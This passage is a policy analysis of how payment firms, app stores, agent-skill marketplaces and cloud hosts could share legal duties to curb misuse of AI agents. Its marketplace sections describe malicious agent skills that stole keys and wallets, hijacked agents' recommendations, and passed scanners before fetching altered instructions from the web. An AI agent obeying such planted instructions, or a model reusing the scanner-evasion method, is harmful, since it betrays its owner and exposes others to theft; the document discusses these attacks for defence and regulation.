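Spammers' experience suggests that shoppers' reluctance to switch payment methods limits this kind of displacement. Some of the operations that McCoy and colleagues followed tried bank cheques, Western Union and Bitcoin after losing card payments. The software sellers' attempts failed, by all accounts. Cards had brought in more than 95 per cent of one large online pharmacy's revenue, and few customers would bother to pay another way. A fake shop that accepts only stablecoins would probably lose most of its victims at the checkout. Investment fraudsters are less constrained, because a victim who believes in a cryptocurrency investment expects to pay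 in cryptocurrency.

Agents that can spend money could weaken this protection. A person may hesitate to buy tokens and send them to a stranger, but an agent with a stablecoin balance can send them in seconds. Companies are building systems for stablecoin payments by agents, partly because agents may need to make many payments too small to justify card fees. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* describes a paper suggesting that agents could speed up the adoption of stablecoins and other payment methods without established refund procedures. There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. An owner can reduce the risk by limiting the agent to cards, and lawmakers could make that the default for consumer agents.

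The largest stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens at a particular address, even though they often don't know who controls it. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law that takes effect by January 2027, will require issuers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and to be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it. Freezing stolen tokens works only if somebody reports the theft before the thief exchanges them for a cryptocurrency that no company controls, which can take only minutes.

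The exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money are more practical gatekeepers. Criminals who need ordinary money for expenses such as rent usually have to use one eventually, and exchanges in most large economies must already identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Requiring exchanges to respond immediately to documented theft reports would help more than adding further identity checks.

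### Harms that involve no payment

In most intrusions, payment firms see only the operator's ordinary bills. Making banks liable for intrusions would therefore lead them to avoid cloud hosts and AI companies, or their customers, without making hospitals any safer.

Extortion is a partial exception. A gang that steals a hospital's records and demands a ransom has to receive the money, usually in cryptocurrency, so an exchange or stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze it. Freezing the money makes the crime less profitable, but it happens after the break-in and can't recover the data.

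For fraud, the legal duty should fall mainly on the firms that provide the account receiving the money. These acquirers and receiving banks should share the cost of refunding victims, be allowed to hold suspicious funds for a few days, and be required to investigate before closing an account. New merchants could get their money faster by posting a deposit or showing proof of delivery. This would help honest shops, while a fake shop would have to buy stock, forge the evidence or wait for its money until after its victims had complained.

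## App stores and extension marketplaces

An operator who uses an agent to build fake shops or break into hospitals has little need for an app store, because the agent can run on a rented server without anybody's approval. Stores matter more for preventing hijacking, because people extend their agents with software from strangers, and a malicious add-on can take over an honest owner's agent.

Phone app stores, chiefly Apple's App Store and Google Play, distribute complete apps, some of which are agents. Browser-extension stores distribute small programs that can read and change the web pages a person visits. The newest marketplaces distribute add-ons for agents. One common type is a skill, a text file that tells an agent how to do a task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. Another is a tool server, a program an agent can call to do something such as search a database.

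A skill can usually access everything its user can. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a supposed calculator whose code let a stranger control the user's computer.

### How a store reviews software

The big phone stores have the most developed process:

1. The developer opens an account and may have to prove their identity. Apple rejected more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK.
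2. Software scans each submission for malware and forbidden behaviour. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.
3. A human reviewer may try the app and compare it with its description.
4. The phone makes the app ask for permission to use such things as the camera or the user's contacts, and the store can refuse apps that ask for too much.
5. The store checks apps again after release and removes those that break its rules.
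6. If an app is dangerous, the company that runs the store can often disable copies already on people's phones.

The early steps make the store a bouncer, which decides what software to admit, and the last two make it a chaperone, which monitors the software after admission. The store doesn't monitor the software's users, because it sees little of what they do with it.

### What Apple and Google catch

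Apple rejected 2.1 million of 9.1 million submissions, or 23 per cent, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Many of the rejected apps were probably faulty rather than harmful. Apple cited the "performance" section of its rules, which covers crashes and unfinished apps as well as hidden features, in about 65 per cent of rejections, and the safety section in 7 per cent. It also closed about 193,000 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud.

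Some dishonest apps pass review and then change. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) reports that Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for doing this.

Developers appealed against 26,305 app removals and won 423 times, a success rate of 1.6 per cent. They won 4.9 per cent of appeals over closed accounts. Apple says this is because most of these cases involved fraud or illegality, which may well be right, but Apple decides the appeals itself.

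Google blocked 1.75 million apps in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It had blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024, heise online's *Google* notes. Google credits its preventive measures for the drop, but the number would also fall if reviewers missed more bad apps, so it can't show on its own whether the store became safer.

Independent studies give a better idea of what gets past app review. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) draws on a security company's records from 12 million Android devices. Google Play accounted for 87 per cent of all app installations and 67 per cent of unwanted ones, a category that includes malware. Other app markets accounted for 5.7 per cent of installations but more than 10 per cent of unwanted ones. Google's review therefore seems to reduce the risk, although its store still supplied most unwanted apps because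 it supplied most apps overall.

Browser extensions have a worse record. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions with malware, rule violations or known security flaws affected almost 350 million users over three years. Many of these extensions stayed in the store for years.

### Why approval says little about an agent

Review works best on software that behaves the same way before and after approval. A reviewer can check whether a torch app copies the user's contacts, but an agent's behaviour depends on what its owner asks, what it reads while working, and a model that usually runs on another company's servers.

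Suppose a reviewer tests an agent app by asking it to book a restaurant. The next day, the developer leaves the program on the phone unchanged but switches to a cheaper model that is easier to deceive. The day after that, a user tells the agent to email 500 pensioners about a fake tax refund.

The security firm AIR demonstrated a similar gap in June 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR got a harmless-looking skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill included a command for agents to fetch further instructions from the web, and AIR changed those instructions after the checks. Hoppe (2026) argues in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that ordinary scanners could not have caught this because review and use happen at different times. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but this is its own count and it sells security products.

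Apple bans apps from downloading code that changes what they do. In October 2026, it also banned undisclosed or hidden features that appear after approval, according to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). These rules give Apple clear grounds to remove a dishonest app once it notices the change. They fit agents less well, because an agent can gain a new ability when its model improves, without the developer adding anything.

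Permissions remain useful after review because they limit what an agent can do, no matter what it reads or who instructs it. An agent without permission to send money can't pay a fraudster. But an agent needs broad permissions to be useful. One that manages somebody's email, for example, has to be able to read and send it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that when ClawHub opened, a publisher needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. In early February 2026, security researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys for AI models. Attackers run agents on stolen keys, so weak checks at a marketplace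 can also contribute to intrusions elsewhere.

ClawHub responded by checking every new skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub approves skills that look benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Once installed, one of them let its publisher change which financial products the agent recommended. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Five cases are too few to show how common the problem was, but *MalSkills* (2026) examined about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces. It confirmed 400 as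 malicious, including 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces that had security checks.

Adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem, because they rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mostly finds malicious code, while NVIDIA's tool looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. None fully observes what an agent does when it uses a skill.

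ClawHub's automated review, which combines the scanners' results with other evidence, classified only 206 of the skills as malicious. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have lost more than half its catalogue, including 15,273 skills that the review classified as clean, and still missed 50 of the 206. The review relies on an AI model and can be wrong, so these numbers compare one automated judgment with others.

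Running the skills gives better evidence but takes more work. Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills from two other marketplaces and used software to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these on an isolated machine, with fake passwords as bait, and then reviewed 762 by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, only about 4 per cent of those the software had picked out. The marketplaces removed all 157 after hearing about them.

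### Checking who the developer is

A few publishers account for much of the known malware. A single actor made 54 per cent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes 703 malicious ClawHub skills largely to a few big campaigns. Banning these publishers would have removed a lot of malware at once, but banned publishers can easily return when new accounts are free. Identity checks would make returning harder. They could also stop publishers from posing as well-known companies, a problem Underhill (2026) describes in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*.

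The concentration may partly reflect what is easy to detect, since hundreds of near-identical skills are easier to find than one carefully made fake. Professional criminals can also get around identity checks by buying verified accounts. The checks still make more sense for publishers than for everyone who rents a server, because there are far fewer publishers than users and each publisher asks strangers to trust their software.

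Google is extending this idea beyond its own store. In 2026 it began opening developer verification to all Android developers, including those who distribute apps through websites or rival stores. It planned to start blocking unverified developers' apps in September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for experienced users who accept the risk. Students and hobbyists can share apps with a limited number of devices without full verification. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, objected that the plan would make its developers register with a competitor and could end the project.

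### Bad software and bad users

The table applies the four questions about gatekeepers to each kind of store.

| Store | What it can see | What it can stop | Where a refused wrongdoer can go | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app store | The app's code, permissions and developer | New installations and often existing copies | A website, a computer or, on some phones, another store | The developer may lose most of its customers |
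| Browser-extension store | The extension's code, permissions and developer | New installations and often existing copies | A website or an ordinary computer program | The developer may lose its users |
| Agent add-on marketplace | The skill's instructions and scripts, but not everything it fetches later | New downloads from that marketplace | Another marketplace or a public code site | The author loses an audience but can still share the file |

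A store can catch a malicious publisher much more easily than a malicious user. A publisher who wants to steal passwords has to submit software that reviewers can examine, whereas a criminal who downloads an ordinary agent looks like any other customer. The store also has a commercial reason to protect its users, but much less reason to protect outsiders whom those users attack.

Stores sometimes protect bystanders. In October 2026 Apple tightened its rules on apps that make fake nude images of real people (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*; Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). The people in the pictures are usually not the app's users. ClawHub similarly judged a skill malicious because it promoted ways around websites' defences against bots, even though it need not harm the person who installs it. In both cases the product's purpose is visible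 in the product, which isn't true of a general-purpose agent that can search company networks for weaknesses for either a security tester or a thief.

A liability rule should reflect this difference. It makes sense to hold a store responsible for careless review of software that attacks its users, and for continuing to distribute tools it knows are made to harm others. Holding it responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose agent would mainly encourage it to stop carrying agents.

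In *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, Martin (2021) proposes a rule for online marketplaces that could cover the first group. A marketplace would have to compensate an injured buyer if it could control the seller's access and benefited financially from the sale. Martin expects marketplaces to admit mainly sellers who can pay for the harm they cause in response. For apps, that would favour established companies over hobbyists. A marketplace that gives skills away would probably escape the rule because it earns nothing from the transaction.

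Economic theory offers mixed support for making platforms liable. The model in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?* implies that liability is more likely to help consumers when platforms compete, and less likely to when a platform sells its own products or its sellers are judgment-proof (unable to pay damages or beyond the reach of a lawsuit). Apple and Google have great market power and offer their own apps, which weakens the case for making them liable. But in the model, liability also encourages a platform to screen out judgment-proof sellers, and anonymous publishers of malicious skills fit that description well.

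### Age checks in Texas and Utah

The most ambitious recent laws on app stores concern children. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and display age ratings. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025. The judge compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act Enjoined*.

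On 4 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas's law restricting minors' access to app stores take effect while the case continues (Fifth Circuit, 2026). It found that app listings propose commercial transactions, even when the app is free, so the law probably faces an easier constitutional test than a restriction on books would. The Supreme Court left that order in place on 6 July (Totenberg and Martin, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposed the law, argues that the appeals court's reasoning threatens a great deal of protected speech (WLF, 2026).

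In *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, Sellers (2026) reports that the appeals court heard arguments in August. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws, but a lawsuit delayed enforcement in Utah, and Louisiana postponed its law until 2027.

Age checks do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of agents, because an adult criminal can pass them. The litigation over them matters more, because if the Fifth Circuit's reasoning stands, states could more easily require stores to verify publishers or remove dangerous add-ons. The bookshop comparison is harder to dismiss for a marketplace of skills, though, since a skill may consist entirely of written instructions.

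As the Fifth Circuit reads it, the Texas law also protects a store from liability if it relies in good faith on a developer's age rating that turns out to be wrong. This protection is worth copying in a law on agents, which could cover a store that relied on a publisher's description after doing the required checks. The protection should end when the store receives good evidence that the description is false.

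### Security and the exclusion of rivals

Any duty to keep out dangerous software gives a store another reason to keep out competitors. In March 2026, Apple blocked updates to Replit, Vibecode and other apps that let people create software by describing it to AI. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple cited its long-standing ban on code that changes what an app does. The ban addresses a real concern, because Apple can't review the programs users will create with an app when it reviews the app itself.

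Critics suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates* describes the decision as a move against potential competition. Tsai (2026), in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, notes that Apple could lose revenue if people create software that bypasses its store. Apple later removed another vibe coding app, Anything, which had been available since November without trouble. Both motives could have played a part, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

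The conflict may soon worsen. Pandey (2026) reports in *Apple’s next App Store could put AI agents on your iPhone* that Apple is exploring a store for AI agents. If it opens one, Apple will review other companies' agents while promoting its own assistant, Siri.

Governments can also use app stores' power to remove apps. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, 1,213 of them in Russia. If a law gave stores more control over which agents people may use, governments could demand that stores block agents too.

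The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to separate security from commercial control. Apple and Google must let people install other app stores, but they may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. In the EU, Apple does a basic check of apps from other sources for malware and misleading descriptions, but doesn't apply all of its own store's rules on content and business. Opening phones to other stores probably makes them somewhat less secure, judging by the Android study. Apple reported 2.9 million blocked attempts in one month to install or open apps from unapproved sources, a figure SecurityBrief UK repeats. That figure doesn't show how much less secure phones become, because some of those apps may have been harmless.

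A law against misuse could keep the same separation. The company that controls the phone would disable proven malware from any source, and each store would be responsible for its own review. A store that refused an agent on security grounds would have to cite the rule and the evidence, and the developer could appeal to somebody outside the company.

### Agents from outside the stores

Many agents are available in a web browser and require no installation. Users can install OpenClaw on a computer themselves, and anyone can copy a skill from a public code site such as GitHub. The two marketplaces that Liu and colleagues studied mostly list skills stored on GitHub, so removing a listing may leave the original file online.

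Stores are nearly useless against operators who intend harm, because those operators can get the same software elsewhere in minutes. Stores are more effective against malicious publishers, who need victims, because most people install software from wherever is easiest. A publisher banned from ClawHub can post the same skill on an obscure website, but will probably reach far fewer agents there.

Victims can also be slow to discover an attack. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes copies of ordinary skills that attackers later made malicious, including one family with 1.7 million downloads. That figure may exaggerate the number of victims, since attackers in the early ClawHub campaign inflated their download counts. Deleting a skill from the marketplace doesn't clean the computers that already have it, and some of the early malware was built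 to keep running after the user removed the skill.

The law should therefore require a marketplace to warn everyone who downloaded a skill that turns out to be malicious, and to tell model API providers if the skill was stealing their customers' keys. It should also require larger marketplaces to verify publishers, recheck skills that fetch new instructions, and act within hours on well-documented reports. A volunteer who runs a small list of skills couldn't do all of this, but could remove a malicious skill and post a warning.

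## Dividing duties among several gatekeepers

A marketplace that finds a skill stealing API keys can remove the skill, but only the model provider can cancel the keys. When agents are misused, one firm often has the evidence while another has the means of stopping the harm. Making every firm in the chain a gatekeeper helps less than it seems to, and it shuts out a larger number of honest customers.

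### What each extra gate adds

Much of the theory of gatekeeper liability assumes that one firm oversees a transaction, or that each of several firms could stop a fraud alone. Tuch objects in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that the fraud each lawyer, accountant or banker on a share offering can prevent depends partly on what the others do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 online shops each apply to a payment firm, a cloud host and an advertising service, and that 1,000 of the shops are fake. The payment firm turns away 50 per cent of the fakes, the cloud host 20 per cent and the advertising service 40 per cent. If the firms make their mistakes independently, 24 per cent of the fakes (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6), or 240 shops, get past all three.

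But the firms may all look for the same signs, such as a stolen passport or an address from an earlier fraud. If the host and the advertising service catch only shops that the payment firm would have refused anyway, 50 per cent of the fakes still get through, the same as with the payment firm alone. Firms that check different evidence, such as chargebacks and complaints about advertisements, are much more likely to catch fakes that the others miss.

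The errors against honest shops also add up. Suppose the payment firm and the advertising service each wrongly refuse 1 per cent of honest shops, and the host 0.5 per cent. A shop that needs all three services is harmed if any of them refuses it. At least one firm refuses about 2.5 per cent of honest shops, or 2,455 of the 99,000, even though no firm's error rate is above 1 per cent. The table shows what each gate contributes when the other two are already in place and errors are independent.

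| Gate | Extra fake shops it stops | Extra honest shops it shuts out | Honest shops shut out per fake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | 240 | 975 | 4 |
| Cloud host | 60 | 485 | 8 |
| Advertising service | 160 | 975 | 6 |

The host has the lowest error rate but does the most harm to honest shops for each fake it stops. A lawmaker who looked at each firm separately would miss this.

Displacement weakens the result further. If half of the fakes that the payment firm refuses find another way to take money, 250 return and 120 of those get past the other two gates, which raises the share that gets through from 24 to 36 per cent. USAID (2024) describes the same pattern in money laundering, where people under sanctions may turn to gatekeepers without comprehensive duties.

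Firms may also do less because other firms are checking too. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studied American regulators that order large companies to police their business partners. When several government agencies share responsibility for a problem, each faces less pressure to act and tends to leave it to the others, and Van Loo expects companies to behave similarly. A firm can save money by relying on another firm's checks of the same customer. If each gate in the example became ten percentage points less effective, about 38 per cent of the fakes would get through, even without displacement.

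Some monitoring is only for show. In one case Van Loo cites, a healthcare company sent written reprimands to a telemarketer that was breaking the rules. The company's representative then reassured the telemarketer, "I just have to cover all bases". Such a company could pass an inspection that only counted warnings.

### Joining the fragments

Several gatekeepers are most useful when they can combine what they know. In the earlier worked example, a model API provider's detector flagged 10,094 accounts, of which only 95 were harmful. If cloud hosts had received credible complaints against half of the harmful operators and 0.5 per cent of the innocent ones, about 48 harmful and 50 innocent accounts would be both flagged and the subject of a complaint. The chance that a flagged account is harmful would therefore rise from under 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent when there is also a complaint.

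The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a legitimate security tester could both set off the detector and draw a complaint. About half of the flagged wrongdoers would have no complaint against them. The combined list is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but an account shouldn't be cleared just because it isn't on the list.

Gadinis and Mangels, in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, would have a regulator combine what different gatekeepers report. They argue that firms avoid learning too much about their clients when liability depends on knowledge or negligence. Their proposal, modelled on anti-money-laundering law, would require gatekeepers to report suspicions long before they had proof. A firm can become suspicious even if it handles only part of a client's business, and it often does so early, before it has much to lose by upsetting the client. Firms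 can also let a compliance department decide whether to report, whose staff depend less on any one client.

A gatekeeper that reported its suspicions and kept acting in good faith would gain immunity from lawsuits over what it had reported. Tuch argues in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the scope of this immunity creates a dilemma. If it is narrow, an underwriter that reports a suspicion must still investigate the client fully, and may face a stricter standard because it has admitted seeing a warning sign. Broad immunity would let the underwriter file a report and stop checking.

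If a cloud host had only narrow immunity from liability, reporting a suspicious agent could create evidence against it. Broad immunity could protect a host that reported an attack but left the machine running. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by barring victims from using the report to prove what the host knew, while keeping the host liable if it failed to isolate a machine that was plainly attacking somebody.

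The other worry is that firms will flood regulators with incomplete reports. Gadinis considers this possibility but is reassured by American banking, where agencies were using over 1.5 million suspicious activity reports a year. By fiscal 2025 the number had reached 4.8 million. Gadinis also describes more than a hundred teams that review the reports at weekly or monthly meetings. That schedule may suit a long tax investigation, but an agent can finish a break-in within hours.

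Tuch supports the proposal despite these objections and suggests extending it so that gatekeepers on the same transaction share information. They may suspect nothing until they pool what they know, so a duty to report suspicions might never apply. The extension suits agents better than the original proposal does, because a host that receives a complaint can ask the model provider about the same operator within minutes, without waiting for an official to read a report.

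### Identifiers and logs

Two firms can combine their evidence only if they can tell they are dealing with the same agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The case for identifiers is strongest when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

Existing credentials don't do this job well. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explain that the access token an agent uses at one online service can't link its activity there to its activity at another. A token also can't connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates. An operator could have one agent create twenty others, each probing a different hospital, and the hospitals' complaints would appear to concern twenty unrelated attackers. An identifier that recorded the parent agent would let a host or provider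 stop the whole group.

The identifier also has to be usable outside the firm that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a local identifier, which works only within one organisation's systems, from a global one, which anybody on the internet can use. Mapping the global identifier to the local one lets the agent's home organisation confirm that the agent exists.

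*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how identifiers would work with logs. The firm that runs an agent can record most of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a bank or booking site can record only its own dealings with the agent. If victims report a scam, a regulator could find the identifier in the payment records, look up who runs the agent, and ask that firm to investigate or shut down the agent.

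Criminals have no reason to label their agents honestly, and those who run open-weight models can leave the label off. Banks and other services could respond by refusing agents that lack an identifier from a trusted firm. But an agent can pose as a human user, perhaps with forged documents, and thieves can steal identifiers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues also warn that the firms able to issue accepted identifiers would gain power over everyone else. They suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services and supporting free certification like that of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates for websites.

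A certificate is worth little if the issuer doesn't check anything. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often did no checks, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it hadn't certified.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person. Such a registry would most help victims of hijacked or malfunctioning agents, because the owners of those agents have no reason to hide. It would help less against fraudsters, who would register their agents under a shell company or not register them at all.

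Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and release it when the law requires, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. The agent then wouldn't have to display the name to everyone. Even so, attackers could learn from a leaked log which agents handle valuable accounts and which websites to plant hidden instructions on.

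### What firms may tell one another

Banks can already share suspicions about money laundering, and acquirers share a list of merchants they have dropped. In computer security, companies in many industries exchange technical details of attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged this by protecting companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing such details. It required them to first remove personal information they knew was unrelated to the threat. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025, so a law on agents should contain its own version of these protections.

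Privacy law limits how much more firms can share, since an agent's records can reveal a lot about its owner. Chan and colleagues suggest controlling how detailed the shared information is and how many records each recipient can see. A regulator studying trends needs only totals, while an investigator looking for one operator needs a name. The investigator should have to justify the request, and a third party could decide whether to grant it.

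Antitrust law is a concern because many of these firms compete. Google and Microsoft, for example, both rent out cloud computing and sell access to AI models. A cloud host that could demand details about a smaller AI company's customers might use that information to win those customers. Van Loo makes a similar point about Amazon, which has a reputation for studying its suppliers' businesses and then taking the work in-house. Competitors that agree to refuse a customer may also be joining an illegal boycott.

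A sensible rule would let firms share facts about an incident, such as the time of an attack, the addresses involved and the stolen key, but not their conclusions about the customer. Each recipient would have to check its own records before refusing anyone. This is slower than a shared blacklist, but it makes one firm's mistake much less likely to cut a customer off from every service it needs.

### Who pays when several gates fail

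Suppose a fake shop costs its victims $90,000, and the payment firm, the host and the advertising service are equally responsible for missing it. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $90,000 from any one of the firms, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. Under proportionate liability, each firm pays only its own $30,000 share. If the host has gone bankrupt, the victims lose its share under the proportionate rule, while the two remaining firms bear that loss under the joint rule.

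Joint liability protects victims well, but it lets careless firms leave rich ones to pay for the harm they cause. A large payment firm might end up paying for a host it has never dealt with and can't influence. Proportionate liability is fairer to the payment firm but can weaken its incentive to prevent harm. If a check that costs $40,000 would prevent a $90,000 loss, it is worth doing, but a firm that expects to pay only a third of the loss, or $30,000, won't do it.

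Guttel, Procaccia and Winter argue that sharing liability can also lead firms to take too much care, whatever formula a court uses to divide the loss. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) adds that dividing the loss according to each firm's contribution encourages firms to act strategically in ways that leave society worse off. Courts would also find it very hard to say how much a missed chargeback contributed to a fraud compared with a missed complaint about an advertisement.

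The law can avoid much of this by giving each firm a specific task and holding it liable if it fails to do it. Tuch also favours fault-based liability over strict liability when gatekeepers depend on one another, according to a 2010 post on the Sustainable Finance Blog. The post warns that gatekeepers often protect themselves by narrowing what they agree to check, which leaves gaps for a dishonest client. The law therefore has to define the tasks and assign every important one to a gatekeeper.

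Singapore has tried dividing duties to prevent phishing scams. In late 2021 and early 2022, scammers took S$13.7 million from about 800 customers of the bank OCBC. Banks and telecoms firms there have had separate duties since 16 December 2024, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) explains. The central bank and the telecoms regulator, IMDA, expect a firm that breaches its duties to compensate the victims.

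The order of payment is known as a waterfall. Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) describes the original proposal, in which the bank bears the full loss if it failed in its duties. If only the telecoms firm failed in its duties, it pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

Victims and firms can predict the result, and nobody has to estimate percentages of blame. But a telecoms firm that expects the bank to fail in its duties has little to fear from failing in its own, because the bank will pay everything. A law on agents could fix this by fining each firm for its own breach, whether or not another firm compensates the victim. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a victim should get nothing when every gatekeeper did its job. Victims fare better under Britain's reimbursement scheme, where the two banks usually split the cost regardless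 of fault.

Contracts can redistribute some of these costs. A host can require a reseller to identify its customers, allow inspections, answer complaints within an hour and pay for any losses it causes. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, would hold gatekeepers strictly liable for securities fraud but let them cap their share of the liability by contract. They would have to disclose the cap so that investors could see how much risk each gatekeeper was willing to bear.

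Partnoy's idea depends on investors who can read the cap and adjust the price they pay. A hospital whose records an agent steals has no contract with the attacker's host, so it has no price to adjust. Firms should therefore be able to agree on which of them finally bears a loss, but not to reduce what an outsider can claim. A large provider also shouldn't be able to pass its fines to a small reseller, because it would then have less reason to obey the law itself. An operator's promise to pay is useless if the operator is judgment-proof.

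### Safeguards for people who are refused

Gatekeeping gives private companies a power that governments normally exercise under legal limits. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed duties could create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". American laws on fair procedure and access to government records don't apply to private companies. Courts have refused to treat even electric utilities and nursing homes as part of the state, so a customer who is turned away is unlikely to win a constitutional claim. In a review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Hickman also sees little role for the courts in holding these companies to account.

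Van Loo sees some advantages in using large companies as gatekeepers, because they know their industries and have far more staff than their regulators. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. But Van Loo found no direct evidence on how well large companies police others, although one study found that more frequent government inspections reduced factories' pollution by about 3 per cent. Van Loo concludes that a public agency must watch the gatekeepers.

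A firm that refuses a customer should first give a reason specific enough for the customer to answer, such as "a victim reported an attack from this machine at 14:10", and say whether the information came from another firm. If an immediate explanation would help a criminal escape, the firm could delay it for a fixed period, but would need a regulator's approval to delay it longer.

An appeal should go first to someone who didn't make the original decision, and then to someone outside the company. An independent body could handle small cases cheaply if gatekeepers funded it and paid extra for each case they lost. When several firms have refused a customer because of one report, the firm that made the report should hear the appeal and send any correction to all the others. Otherwise the customer could win against one firm and still be refused by the rest.

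Gatekeepers should also publish their error rates. Successful appeals are a poor measure, because many honest people never appeal. A better method would be for outside reviewers to re-examine a random sample of refusals. If they checked 400 and found 40 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. Separate figures for small businesses, researchers and foreign customers could show whether most of the errors affected one group.

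Firms may also use security as an excuse to keep out agents that threaten their business. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that platforms should be free to refuse uncertified agents, but not certified ones merely because they are automated. To be certified, an agent would need its user's permission, keep records that others can audit and stop when the user withdraws consent. In their economic model, this works better than leaving the choice entirely to the platform or the user, but their simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effect in a real market.

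### Choosing gatekeepers, step by step

A lawmaker can put these considerations in a practical order:

1. **Name the harm.** "Misuse of AI" is too broad, because the firms that can stop fraud may be useless against intrusion. State who loses what, and record how often it happens now.
2. **Find the scarce input.** Look for the service that the wrongdoer needs and can't easily replace.
3. **Test displacement.** Find out where refused wrongdoers would go, and measure total harm, including harm through firms outside the law. Starting with a few firms can help, since a rise in misuse at the others would be an early warning.
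4. **Choose the duty.** Match it to what the firm can see and how quickly it has to act. Add a second gatekeeper only if it will catch cases that the first one misses.
5. **Price the errors.** Compare the harm that the duty prevents with the losses of innocent customers, including the time they spend waiting for an appeal.
6. **Set a review date.** Decide in advance what would count as failure, and let the duty lapse if nobody can show that it works.

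In the fake-shop case, shoppers lose money paying for goods that never arrive. The scarce input is a way to take card payments, so the first gatekeeper should be the firm that holds the merchant's account. Its main duty would be to delay suspicious payouts and investigate. Operators who are refused an account may move to bank transfers or stablecoins, so the government has to count losses across all these payment methods. Advertising services are a sensible second gatekeeper because they can stop a shop from reaching new victims after the first complaints, before the payment firm has seen many chargebacks.

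Suppose the duty prevents $5 million of fraud a year but wrongly delays payouts to 1,000 honest shops. If each delay costs a shop $500, the duty is clearly worthwhile. If a tenth of those shops go out of business, at a loss of $60,000 each, it does more harm than good. Letting an honest shop prove delivery and get its money quickly might matter more than improving the fraud detector. The review could come after two years, once the complaints that take longer have arrived.

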